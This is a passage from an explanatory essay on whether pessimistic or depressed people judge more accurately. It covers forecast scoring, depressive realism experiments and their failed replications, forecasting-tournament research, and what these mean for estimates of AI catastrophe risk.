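| Carla with 15 points subtracted | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that uncertainty reflects how hard the questions are, not the forecaster's skill. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. Anyone could have scored 0.09 in the first world by always saying 10%, so Ann's 0.0925 there doesn't show that she is more skilled than Carla, who scored 0.1725 in the second.

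The last row of the table shows that Carla's lean is easy to remove once someone has noticed it, but no fixed correction could help Ann or Ben tell one event from another. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts who predict company earnings, draws the same distinction and so doesn't count an absence of bias as expertise. It also found that large biases were common among these analysts, whose forecasts are closely followed, so people often don't correct for bias even when they could.

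Calibration can improve while forecasts get worse overall. Resin examined a method for recalibrating AI systems that classify images. On one standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration by about 85%, but it reduced discrimination so much that the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrong answers rose from about 5% to 11%.

Calling pessimists "more accurate" could mean that they have less lean, better calibration, better discrimination or a lower Brier score. Only better discrimination would show that gloomy people notice real dangers that calmer people miss, the possibility that makes premise 2 of the debunking argument uncertain.

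### When the gloomy answer is always right

A researcher can't tell whether a pessimist judges well by looking only at the events that happened, or only at those that didn't. On the events that happened, Ben's score is better than Ann's (0.4225 against 0.7225) in both worlds, including the one where Ann is the better forecaster. Ann always scores better on the events that didn't happen.

The same problem arises when the right answer is always "no effect". In some experiments on depression, participants judge how much control they have over a light. Someone who always feels powerless will be right whenever they have no control, so researchers also need to include cases where participants have some. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) included both kinds of case in a study of psychiatric patients. The patients were less likely than others to overestimate their control when they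 had none, but they underestimated it when they had some.

Outside the laboratory, people often judge forecasters only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the economists whom newspapers celebrated for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

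Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with an ideal forecaster, who used the available information as well as possible, and an "extremist", who had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times the ideal forecaster's (6.96 against 0.67). But on the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better (1.61 against 2.12). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. For Ben, this means counting how many of the events he put at 35% happened, which would reveal his lean in the first world.

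Long quiet periods likewise make cheerful people look more accurate than they are. In a parable on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen passes over the advisers who study the lava and sometimes raise a false alarm, and promotes those who always say it won't erupt. At these odds, the advisers she promotes have about a 61% chance of a perfect record after 500 years.

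Even an eruption would hardly separate the two advisers' Brier scores. Over 1,000 years with one eruption, an adviser who always said 0% would score 0.001, while one who always said 0.1% would score 0.000999. The logarithmic score, another common measure, would separate them sharply, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that happens. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a researcher detects excessive optimism about rare disasters.

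### One event that happens once or never

A single event can't show anyone's lean or discrimination. Lean is an average, and one outcome is always 0 or 1. Someone who gives a bad event a 20% chance will look 20 points too gloomy if it doesn't happen and 80 points too cheerful if it does, even if 20% was the best possible estimate. Discrimination requires at least one event that happens and one that doesn't.

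In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the median sceptic ended with a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 20%. If there is no catastrophe, the sceptic will have the better Brier score (about 0.000001 against 0.04). If there is one, the concerned participant will (0.64 against almost 1). As with Ann and Ben, the outcome will only show whose number was closer to it.

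Survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence for the sceptic's estimate, and surveying more people wouldn't make it stronger. A researcher with personality scores and p(doom) estimates for 10,000 people would still have only one outcome to compare them with, and everyone who gave the same number would be equally accurate.

The alternative is to judge people by their forecasts of other events. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two reasons to doubt that this works for AI catastrophe. One is that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over. For example, an excellent record on elections would not be a good reason to believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

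The other reason is that an ordinary forecasting record can hardly show whether someone overestimates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

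Much of that figure comes from assuming that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, and only about 800 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Larger errors would show up with far fewer questions. If someone gave 50 unrelated disasters a 10% chance each and was right, there would be only a 0.5% chance that none happened. Researchers can therefore detect a strong bias about rare events if they ask about enough of them, but that wouldn't show whether the same person is equally biased about AI.

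### Accuracy and caution

People may also call someone a pessimist for acting cautiously. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment, how well it matches what happens, and how much it benefits the people who use it. The Brier score measures the match with what happens, but a cautious person may be thinking about the benefits.

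Suppose flood barriers cost $1,000 to put up and prevent $20,000 of damage if the river floods. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the standard rule, which is to act whenever the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss, or 5% in this case. If a homeowner correctly estimates an 8% chance of flooding on 100 occasions and puts up the barriers each time, she will spend $100,000 to prevent about $160,000 of damage. She will also put them up needlessly about 92 times, so her neighbours may think she is very pessimistic even though she hasn't overstated the risk.

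Now suppose the true chance was 2% and she said 8% because she was anxious. She would have spent the same $100,000 to prevent about $40,000 of damage. Caution can justify acting on a small probability but not inflating it, since the rule already accounts for how bad a flood would be.

McKay and Efferson (2010) show in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that if missing a real danger is *z* times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *z*). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 25% when missing the danger is three times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad. Cautious behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a gloomy belief, because the person may simply think that missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

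Some psychologists think evolution has also distorted the beliefs themselves, so that people mistake sticks for snakes. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tested both ideas in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*. Unequal costs changed people's choices in their experiment, but a prompt meant to activate one such bias, the tendency to see an agent behind events, had no detectable effect.

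*A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) describes a survey in which people with similar beliefs behaved very differently. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to have their brains frozen after death, gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it gave 15%. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, made the same distinction between belief and action when discussing the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, which turned out to be far too low. But he argued that even people who put the risk of a disastrous pandemic at 10% or 20% should have begun to prepare, and that many had instead waited for proof.

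Someone who campaigns to pause AI development may likewise have a p(doom) of 2%, while someone who opposes a pause has one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures when billions of lives are at stake, governments shouldn't adopt such measures based on numbers that nobody can justify. Their argument applies whether the person who made the estimate is anxious or calm. The flood rule also assumes that the barriers work. Applying it to AI would require estimates of how much a pause would reduce the danger and what would be lost by pausing, and p(doom) includes neither.

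## Depressive realism and its failed replications

The best-known evidence that gloomy people see the world more accurately comes from experiments published in 1979 by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Students judged how much control a button gave them over a green light, and Alloy and Abramson reported that depressed students were better than the others at noticing when they had none. This result led to the hypothesis of depressive realism, which holds that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than people who aren't depressed. If this were true of judgment in general, learning that someone's belief came from depression would be a reason to give it more weight.

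The idea became very popular. The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn't mean you're more realistic* mentions more than 75 empirical studies and five books about it. In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown drew on it to argue that "positive illusions", such as a slightly flattering view of oneself, are good for mental health. But later researchers found a much smaller effect or none, and most of their explanations for the original result don't require depressed people to see anything more clearly.

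### The button and the light

Alloy and Abramson tested the theory that depressed people feel helpless and so underestimate their influence over events. They sorted students into depressed and non-depressed groups using a symptom questionnaire, so most of the "depressed" group were students in low spirits rather than psychiatric patients. In each of 40 rounds, a student chose whether to press a button, and then a green light either came on or didn't. Afterwards, the student rated their control over the light from 0 to 100.

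The correct answer depends on the contingency between the button and the light:

contingency = chance of the light after pressing − chance of the light after not pressing.

Suppose a student presses the button in half of the rounds, with these results:

| | Light on | Light off | Chance of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Didn't press | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The contingency is 75% − 75% = 0, so the button does nothing. But the student has pressed it and seen the light come on 15 times. Anyone who remembers those 15 rounds better than the 15 in which the light came on without a press will feel that the button works. If the light came on in only a quarter of the rounds, the contingency would still be zero, but the student would see only five such coincidences. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* explains that people give higher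 ratings when the light comes on often, even when they have no control. Psychologists call this the outcome density effect, or more loosely the illusion of control.

Alloy and Abramson ran four experiments, and in two of them the students really did have some control.

| Experiment | Real control | What varied | Depressed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | Amount of control | Accurate | Accurate |
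| 2 | None | How often the light came on | Close to accurate | Too high when the light came on often |
| 3 | None | Winning or losing money | Close to accurate | Too high when winning |
| 4 | Some | Winning or losing money | Accurate | Too low when losing |

The depressed students were also accurate when the button worked, so they were not simply saying "no control" every time. That makes the 1979 result harder to dismiss than many later ones. But "accurate" slightly overstates their performance in the second and third experiments, where, according to *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample*, their ratings were closer to zero than the other students' but not zero.

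### Why depressed students might give lower ratings

Early motivational explanations held that most people like to feel in control, so they take credit for a light that would have come on anyway, and that depressed people have lost this comforting habit. The third and fourth experiments fit this well. Non-depressed students overestimated their control when they were winning money and underestimated it when they were losing, which looks like taking credit and avoiding blame.

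Another possible explanation is that depressed people press the button less. Matute and colleagues (2015) point out in *Illusions of causality* that passivity is part of depression, and a passive participant sees different evidence. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses, someone who presses in 36 of the 40 rounds will see it follow the button about 27 times, but will have only four rounds in which to learn what happens without pressing. There is a 26% chance that the light will come on in no more than two of those four, which would make the button seem useful. For someone who presses in only 20 rounds, the chance of seeing the light in no more than half of the other 20 is 1.4%.

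Luck can also mislead the frequent presser in the other direction. The light has a 32% chance of coming on in all four rounds without a press, which would make pressing seem to *prevent* it. So frequent pressing produces overestimates on average only if people also give the coincidences too much weight, which the outcome density effect suggests they do. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) supported the explanation with a statistical analysis and an experiment. If the explanation is right, the depressed students happened to run a better test of the button, and a cheerful student who pressed as rarely would have given a similar rating.

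Another explanation concerns the pauses between rounds. Rachel Msetfi and colleagues varied the length of the pauses and how often the light came on. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that the original effect appeared only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. Otherwise, non-depressed participants didn't overestimate their control.

During a pause, nobody can press the button and the light is always off. Suppose the student in the first table counts each of the 40 pauses as another occasion when they didn't press. The light then came on in 15 of 60 occasions without a press, or 25%, and the contingency becomes 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points. By that count, a student who reports moderate control is right, and a depressed student who reports almost none has ignored part of the evidence.

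Whether pauses should count is debatable. The researchers asked about rounds, so a careful participant could reasonably leave the pauses out. But to call one group "realistic", an experimenter has to decide whether the correct answer includes the pauses, and that decision determines which group ranks as more accurate.

How participants respond also matters. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* describes experiments on two groups of 46 and 60 students, in which the effect appeared only when participants had to choose between explicit "press" and "don't press" options. The paper attributes the effect to differences in attention. For example, an explicit "don't press" option might make people more aware that doing nothing also tests the button.

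Finally, depressed people may just give lower ratings. Allan, Siegel and Hannah (2007) suggested a psychophysical analysis, which separates how well people detect a signal from how readily they report one. Two students could be equally good at sensing whether a button matters, but one could need more convincing before saying so. In the terms of the previous section, they would have the same discrimination but different leans.

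The psychiatric patients from the previous section, who underestimated their control when they had some, showed this kind of downward bias. According to *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, they judged their control better than other people when they had none largely because they thought the light had come on less often, which is difficult to call realism. But a simple downward shift can't explain all of the 1979 results, because it should have made the depressed students' ratings too low in the first experiment.

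More than one of these explanations can be true, and none accounts for all the results, but they have different implications for the debunking argument. If depressed people are better at noticing when a cause has no effect, their temperament leads them towards the truth, and premise 2 is false for that kind of judgment. If they press less or give lower ratings in general, they will be right in some situations and wrong in others.

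### Averages over many studies

Michael Moore and David Fresco published the first meta-analysis of depressive realism in 2012, covering 75 studies with 7,305 participants. They found that depressed people were more realistic by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = −0.07), which is a tiny difference. If you took one depressed and one non-depressed person at random and guessed that the depressed one was more realistic, you would be right about 52 times in 100 (assuming bell curves).

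Both groups were also too positive on average, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. "Less optimistic" therefore describes the depressed people more accurately than "realistic" does.

The effect varied between kinds of study, in ways that mostly weaken the case for realism. It was −0.15 in studies with no objective standard of reality, but −0.03, or practically nothing, in studies with one. Without an objective standard, researchers have to compare people's views of themselves with something like their friends' opinions, and a gap between the two doesn't show who is right. The effect was also larger when researchers measured depression with a questionnaire (0.16) than with a structured interview (0.04), although interviews identify clinical depression better.

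*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the newest and largest meta-analysis, combined 151 samples with a total of 33,043 participants. It found an equally small average effect in the opposite direction, with depressed people 0.09 standard deviations less accurate.

The two averages conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on which tasks researchers studied. Yeung and colleagues found that realism was more likely when people judged control or contingency, when the task was analytically complex, and when it concerned the participants themselves. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, and when the task was simple, concerned something other than the participant, or involved ambiguous social information. An average that included more button experiments would therefore make depressed people look more realistic than one that included more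 experiments on reading faces.

The meta-analysis also found distortion more often in studies that didn't mention depressive realism. Researchers who know the hypothesis may choose tasks on which they expect to find it, which is legitimate. They may also be more likely to publish results that support it, which would make the effect look larger than it is. These two explanations are hard to distinguish using the meta-analysis.

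The press release, Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, was more enthusiastic. It reports that people in a depressive mood did better than others on a lie-detection task but worse on tasks that involved recognizing other people's emotions. Few readers would guess from its headline that depressed people were, on average, slightly less accurate. It also describes people in a depressive mood as understanding that they had "absolutely no control" over the light, but even the depressed students in the 1979 study thought they had a little.

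### Clinical depression

Most of the evidence contradicts the idea that sadness makes people wiser, even in severe depression, where one might expect the effect to be strongest. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that clinically depressed people showed no depressive realism, even when the researchers encouraged them to ruminate, that is, to dwell on their feelings and problems. They were also subject to the illusion of control.

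A dissertation by Cobbs reached a similar result with several tasks. Depressed patients were no more accurate than other participants, and everyone seemed to judge their control by how often the light came on. They overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. Cobbs compared this with earlier work on milder cases and suggested that mildly depressed people might be more accurate than both healthy people and patients.

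A general lean toward lower ratings could produce such a curve by itself. Suppose healthy people overestimate their control by 20 points, mild depression lowers every rating by 20, and severe depression lowers it by 40. Mildly depressed people would then be exactly right and severely depressed people would be 20 points too low, but neither group would be better than healthy people at telling a working button from a useless one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Yeung and colleagues' finding that distortion is more common in severe depression.

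*Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* provides an incidental test of depressive realism. The patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder reported more depressive symptoms than the healthy participants. When participants' actions had no effect, both groups rated their own influence higher as rewards became more frequent, with no detectable difference between the groups. The researchers hadn't recruited people for depression, so this is weaker evidence than a study designed for the purpose would provide.

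### The 2022 replication

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to replicate the 1979 result. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a plan before collecting the data. The two samples were 246 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 134 undergraduates. All participants filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and other aspects of mental health.

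In each of 40 rounds, participants again chose whether to press a button, then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. Dev and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

| Condition | Light after pressing | Light after not pressing | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control, rare light | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| No control, frequent light | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Some control | 75% | 0% | 75 points |

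The researchers knew how much control people actually had, so they could measure bias as the gap between that and how much people thought they had. They asked about control both during the rounds and at the end so they could compare the running estimates with the final one. Alloy and Abramson had also varied the amount of control in the original study, though some press coverage presented this as an improvement on their work.

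Participants also took an intelligence test and estimated their own scores. This tested the broader hypothesis that depressed people are less overconfident about their abilities as well as their influence.

Dev and colleagues found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to the illusion of control or overconfidence. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, online participants with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the reverse of the original finding. Among the students, depression made little difference. The researchers thought anxiety rather than depression might explain the online result. Because that result appeared in only one of the two samples, it is better treated as a question for future work than as evidence that depression makes people overestimate their control.

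The study was large enough to detect the sort of effect that textbooks describe, but not a tiny one. If the three conditions were equally large, about 127 people had a frequent light and no control, the condition in which non-depressed students misjudged their control in 1979. That sample gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.1. The average effect in the 2012 meta-analysis corresponds to a correlation of about 0.035, which would take around 6,400 people to detect reliably. The replication is therefore good evidence against a substantial effect but almost no evidence about whether the effect is tiny or zero, a difference that hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a depressed friend's judgment.

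### Alloy's reply

Alloy rejected the conclusion. In an interview quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she said that the new team had not directly replicated her study and that "the original findings still hold". She is right that the new study wasn't an exact copy, but some of her objections matter more than others.

Her best objection to the failed replication is that it found no illusion of control among non-depressed participants. The original claim was that depressed people avoid a mistake other people make. If the others don't make it, the experiment can't test the claim properly.

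This objection is also a problem for the hypothesis, because depressive realism matters in everyday life only if the illusion of control is common there. Other research has cast doubt on one supposed source of the illusion. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether letting people choose, for example between equally good lottery tickets, makes them feel more likely to win. It rarely did, and when it did, it was because some people already believed the options weren't equal. But picking a ticket once is different from pressing a button 40 times and watching a light, and many experiments have found that people rate their control higher when the light comes on often. The 2021 result therefore suggests that the illusion of control is less general, but it doesn't explain why the illusion was missing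 in the 2022 study.

Alloy also objected that the new team asked participants repeatedly, rather than only at the end, how likely the light was to come on if they pressed the button. The repeated questions might well have made people think harder about the button and weakened the illusion. But if a few extra questions can remove the effect, it seems unlikely to persist when someone thinks carefully about a subject for weeks.

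She also noted that Dev and colleagues had measured symptoms before the day of the experiment, so participants' moods could have changed by the time they did the task. That would be a serious problem for a hypothesis about mood, but it matters less for a claim about people who are prone to depression, since proneness doesn't disappear over a few days. This defense therefore makes depressive realism more a matter of current mood than of temperament.

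Her last complaint about the design was that the team had repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had the least robust findings. This does limit what the replication shows, because it did not test the experiments with money, which best fit the explanation based on taking credit and avoiding blame. However, most popular accounts describe the second experiment.

Alloy also rejects the popular version of the idea, that depressed people perceive the world more accurately in general. She said this "simply isn't true" and that later studies had identified the particular conditions under which the effect appears. Brian Nosek, a psychologist who has organized large replication projects, called the 2022 study solid but added that "no replication is definitive". Both sides could accept that depressed people sometimes judge their control over a light more accurately, and that this doesn't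 justify trusting their judgment on everything else.

### Confidence and insight into one's own errors

More recent research has turned from judgments about lights to whether depressed and anxious people are better at knowing when they are wrong. This depends on both how confident a person is overall and whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. The two are easy to confuse, and they correspond to lean and discrimination in judgments about one's own answers.

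Suppose Dana and Eli each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Dana is 80% confident in each right answer and 70% confident in each wrong one, so her average confidence is 77%, which is 7 points too high. Eli, who is depressed, is 60% confident when right and 50% confident when wrong, so his average is 57%, which is 13 points too low. Eli is no better than Dana at spotting his mistakes, because both are only 10 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

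The evidence that depressed people are less confident is fairly good. *The Fake IQ Test* reports an experiment in which 30 people with major depression and 20 healthy people took what they believed was an IQ test. Afterwards, the depressed participants thought they had made more mistakes (a difference of 0.81 standard deviations) and rated their performance lower relative to other people's (0.90). These differences are roughly ten times the average effect in either meta-analysis of accuracy. But the test wasn't real, so the results don't show whether the depressed participants' harsher self-judgments were accurate. Within each group, people with more severe depression didn't judge themselves noticeably more harshly.

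The title of Sax, Baddeley and Costa (2023), *Depression impairs metacognitive biases, but not learning*, similarly distinguishes how people assess themselves from how well they learn.

Results on metacognitive sensitivity are mixed. Rouault and colleagues (2018) found that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but somewhat better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Depressive realism requires this kind of evidence, which shows better discrimination and not just lower confidence. But Culot and colleagues (2022) and Agnoli and colleagues (2023) found no difference between depressed patients and healthy people, and Katyal and Fleming (2026) found lower sensitivity in people with more depressive symptoms. Until someone explains why the studies disagree, it would be unwise to assume that anxious or depressed people have either more or less insight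 into their own errors than other people do.

### From judging a light to judging AI

Even if the 1979 effect were large and reliable, it would be hard to apply to AI risk. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a literature review posted on the forum LessWrong, observes that the original study was about people's own influence, not impersonal questions of fact. The students were judging their own control over a light. Whether advanced AI will escape human control by 2100 depends mostly on computer systems, companies and governments, and few of the people who state a p(doom) have much influence over any of them.

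The conditions that Yeung and colleagues identified lead to conflicting predictions about AI risk. Estimating this risk is analytically complex, and complex tasks were associated with realism in their data. But the estimate isn't mainly about oneself, and tasks of that kind were associated with distortion. No one knows how the two effects would combine, and the tasks in their meta-analysis were far simpler than forecasting the effects of a new technology over decades. Both effects would probably be small.

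A participant in the button experiment also gets immediate feedback in each of 40 rounds and can test the button's effect by not pressing it in some rounds. No one can repeat the next century with and without a particular safety law and compare how often humanity survives. The 1979 result was mostly about how people summarize evidence from repeated trials, while estimates of AI catastrophe have to rely on arguments and analogies.

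The illusion of control has a closer counterpart in work on AI safety. Suppose engineers add a safety instruction to an AI model and then see it behave well in 99 of 100 tests. They may conclude that the instruction works. But if the model would have behaved well just as often without it, the contingency is zero, and the engineers have made the same mistake as the students who credited the button. A gloomy engineer might be slower to make this mistake, but might also dismiss an instruction that had raised good behaviour from 60 tests in 100 to 99, as the depressed patients underestimated a button that worked. Running the 100 tests again without the instruction is easier and more reliable than depending on the engineers' temperament.

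## Whether temperament predicts forecasting accuracy

Researchers can also test judgment outside the laboratory by asking people for probabilities of real events and comparing the answers with what happened. They have done this with depressed people's predictions about their own lives and with many thousands of forecasts about politics and technology. They measured temperament in the studies of personal predictions, but have rarely done so in the large tournaments where people forecast world events.

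### Predictions about one's own life

In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) asked 153 people to estimate the probability that each of 40 events would happen to them in the next 30 days. A month later, the participants reported which events had happened. People with many depressive symptoms had been too pessimistic, while those with mild symptoms showed no overall bias in either direction. People with few symptoms had been slightly too optimistic, though this could easily have been chance.

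A bias that changes steadily as symptoms increase would also produce the result for mild symptoms, so that result is not clear evidence of even a limited form of depressive realism. The same kind of bias could have produced the similar result in Cobbs's study of control. People with more symptoms were also less precise about undesirable events.

A newer study, also using 40 events, gave similar results. PsyPost reports that Joseph Maffly-Kipp, Strunk and colleagues surveyed 372 adults three times, a month apart. All had either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. Half of the events were pleasant, such as taking a leisure trip, and half were unpleasant, such as getting a headache. The depressed group underestimated how often pleasant events would happen to them, and the low-symptom group overestimated it. For unpleasant events, depressed people's predictions were less accurate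 but not clearly too high or too low.

The depressed participants also had fewer good experiences than other people, so they were right to expect fewer, but they still underestimated how many they would have.

Both studies relied on participants to report what had happened. Depressed people may forget pleasant events, which would make their low expectations look more accurate than they were, so forgetting can't explain why they looked too pessimistic. People also have some control over events like leisure trips. Someone who doesn't expect to take a trip may never book one, which makes the prediction come true.

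*Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* describes an experiment in which participants estimated how often others would pick them as a teammate, and the researchers counted how often this happened. The more depressed participants started with lower expectations, but their actual popularity didn't explain why. Depression and popularity correlated at −0.17, which with 66 people is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.08, so the more depressed participants may have been somewhat less popular. Across all participants, expectations correlated with popularity at only 0.06, so they were a poor guide to how often people would be picked.

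The evidence on anxiety is weaker. *Depression, Generalized Anxiety Disorder, and Certainty in Pessimistic Predictions about the Future* (2007) reports that students with more symptoms of either condition expected more bad events, but this doesn't show whether they were wrong to. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman asked people with generalized anxiety disorder to write down their worries and later check whether they came true. About 91% did not. This doesn't prove that the participants were too pessimistic, because people often worry about things they consider unlikely. Someone who gives each of ten worries a 10% chance of coming true would expect nine of them not to.

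Researchers who study financial expectations have long records to use, because household surveys ask people each year whether they expect to be better or worse off, then follow up a year later. In *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2021), David de Meza and Chris Dawson used British data of this kind and found that people whose expectations were repeatedly too high or too low had lower well-being than people whose expectations were about right. But they classed people as optimists if their finances turned out worse than they had expected. Optimists in this sense are wrong by definition, so the result doesn't show whether people who score high on the Life Orientation Test make worse financial predictions.

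### What predicts accuracy about world events

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project won and identified the first superforecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined two years of the project's data, covering 743 forecasters and 199 events. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device and who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

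Forecasting skill was fairly stable. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, the two groups still differed in accuracy by more than half a standard deviation. The table lists some correlations with accuracy, measured by Brier score, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

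| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-recognition test | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Neuroticism | Not measured |
| Optimism | Not measured |

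The project assigned people to teams and training at random, so the correlations between these and better accuracy are probably causal. The other correlations could have several causes. Pattern recognition, for example, correlated more strongly with accuracy on the first 50 questions (0.22) than on the last 50 (0.10), perhaps because practice made up for some of the difference in ability.

The training warned people against wishful thinking, so the researchers thought hopes could distort forecasts. But none of the psychological tests would have identified the people most prone to wishful thinking.

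The tests used in IARPA's next tournament also left out neuroticism and optimism. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge that took 51 minutes on average. Among 326 volunteers, the test results plus age, gender and education accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Temperament could account for some of the other 86%, but so could effort, experience or anything else the tests didn't measure. As forecasters built up a record, their past accuracy came to predict their future accuracy better than the tests did.

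More recent work leaves less of the variation in forecasting accuracy for temperament to explain on its own. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a test, developed by a team led by Himmelstein, that predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance. Temperament could still affect accuracy through the skills the test measures. For instance, an anxious person might check the news and update their forecasts more often.

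In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and other measures, none of which was neuroticism or optimism. Their own analysis included one Big Five trait, conscientiousness, because it predicts performance in many jobs. Among 311 Good Judgment forecasters, the more conscientious ones were slightly less accurate (conscientiousness correlated at 0.13 with larger errors). This is weak evidence against the idea that conscientiousness helped the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI become superforecasters.

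*Personality, Cognitive Style, Motivation, and Aptitude Predict Systematic Trends* reports that 927 Americans took a range of psychological tests, including measures of personality, and answered 129 geopolitical forecasting questions over a year. The researchers reduced the psychological measures to four broad dimensions, which predicted accuracy no better than aptitude tests such as the SAT did. Because each dimension combined several measures, this result doesn't show whether neuroticism or optimism alone predicts accuracy.

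Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts came closer to comparing optimists with pessimists. According to CXO Advisory's summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, moderates forecast better than people at either end of a scale from optimist to pessimist. This could be true even if the moderates had no special insight, because unless events turn out extremely well or badly, someone who expects a middling outcome will be less biased than someone who always expects triumph or disaster.

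Tetlock thinks how experts reason matters more than what they believe. He calls people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who draw on many ideas "foxes". In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he gives two examples of hedgehogs, a "doomster" who thinks the world is close to environmental apocalypse and a "boomster" with the opposite outlook. Tetlock found that foxes were better calibrated, but among the Good Judgment forecasters the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. His scale of optimism also measured experts' views of the world, which need not come from their temperament, as with the cardiologist in the first section.

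Even if every forecaster in these tournaments had filled in an optimism questionnaire, it would be hard to see whether temperament biased their forecasts, because many of the questions have no clearly bad outcome. Some forecasters would have been glad to see Bashar al-Assad remain president of Syria and others would not, so a pessimist had no obvious reason to set the probability too high or too low. To look for a bias, researchers would have to separately score questions with a clearly bad outcome, such as an outbreak of bird flu. Such a bias may also matter less than forecasting skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and that the best ones stood out mainly for their discrimination.

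### Forecasts of AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about near-term AI progress and human extinction, providing a rare chance to compare their forecasts on the two subjects. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

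| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

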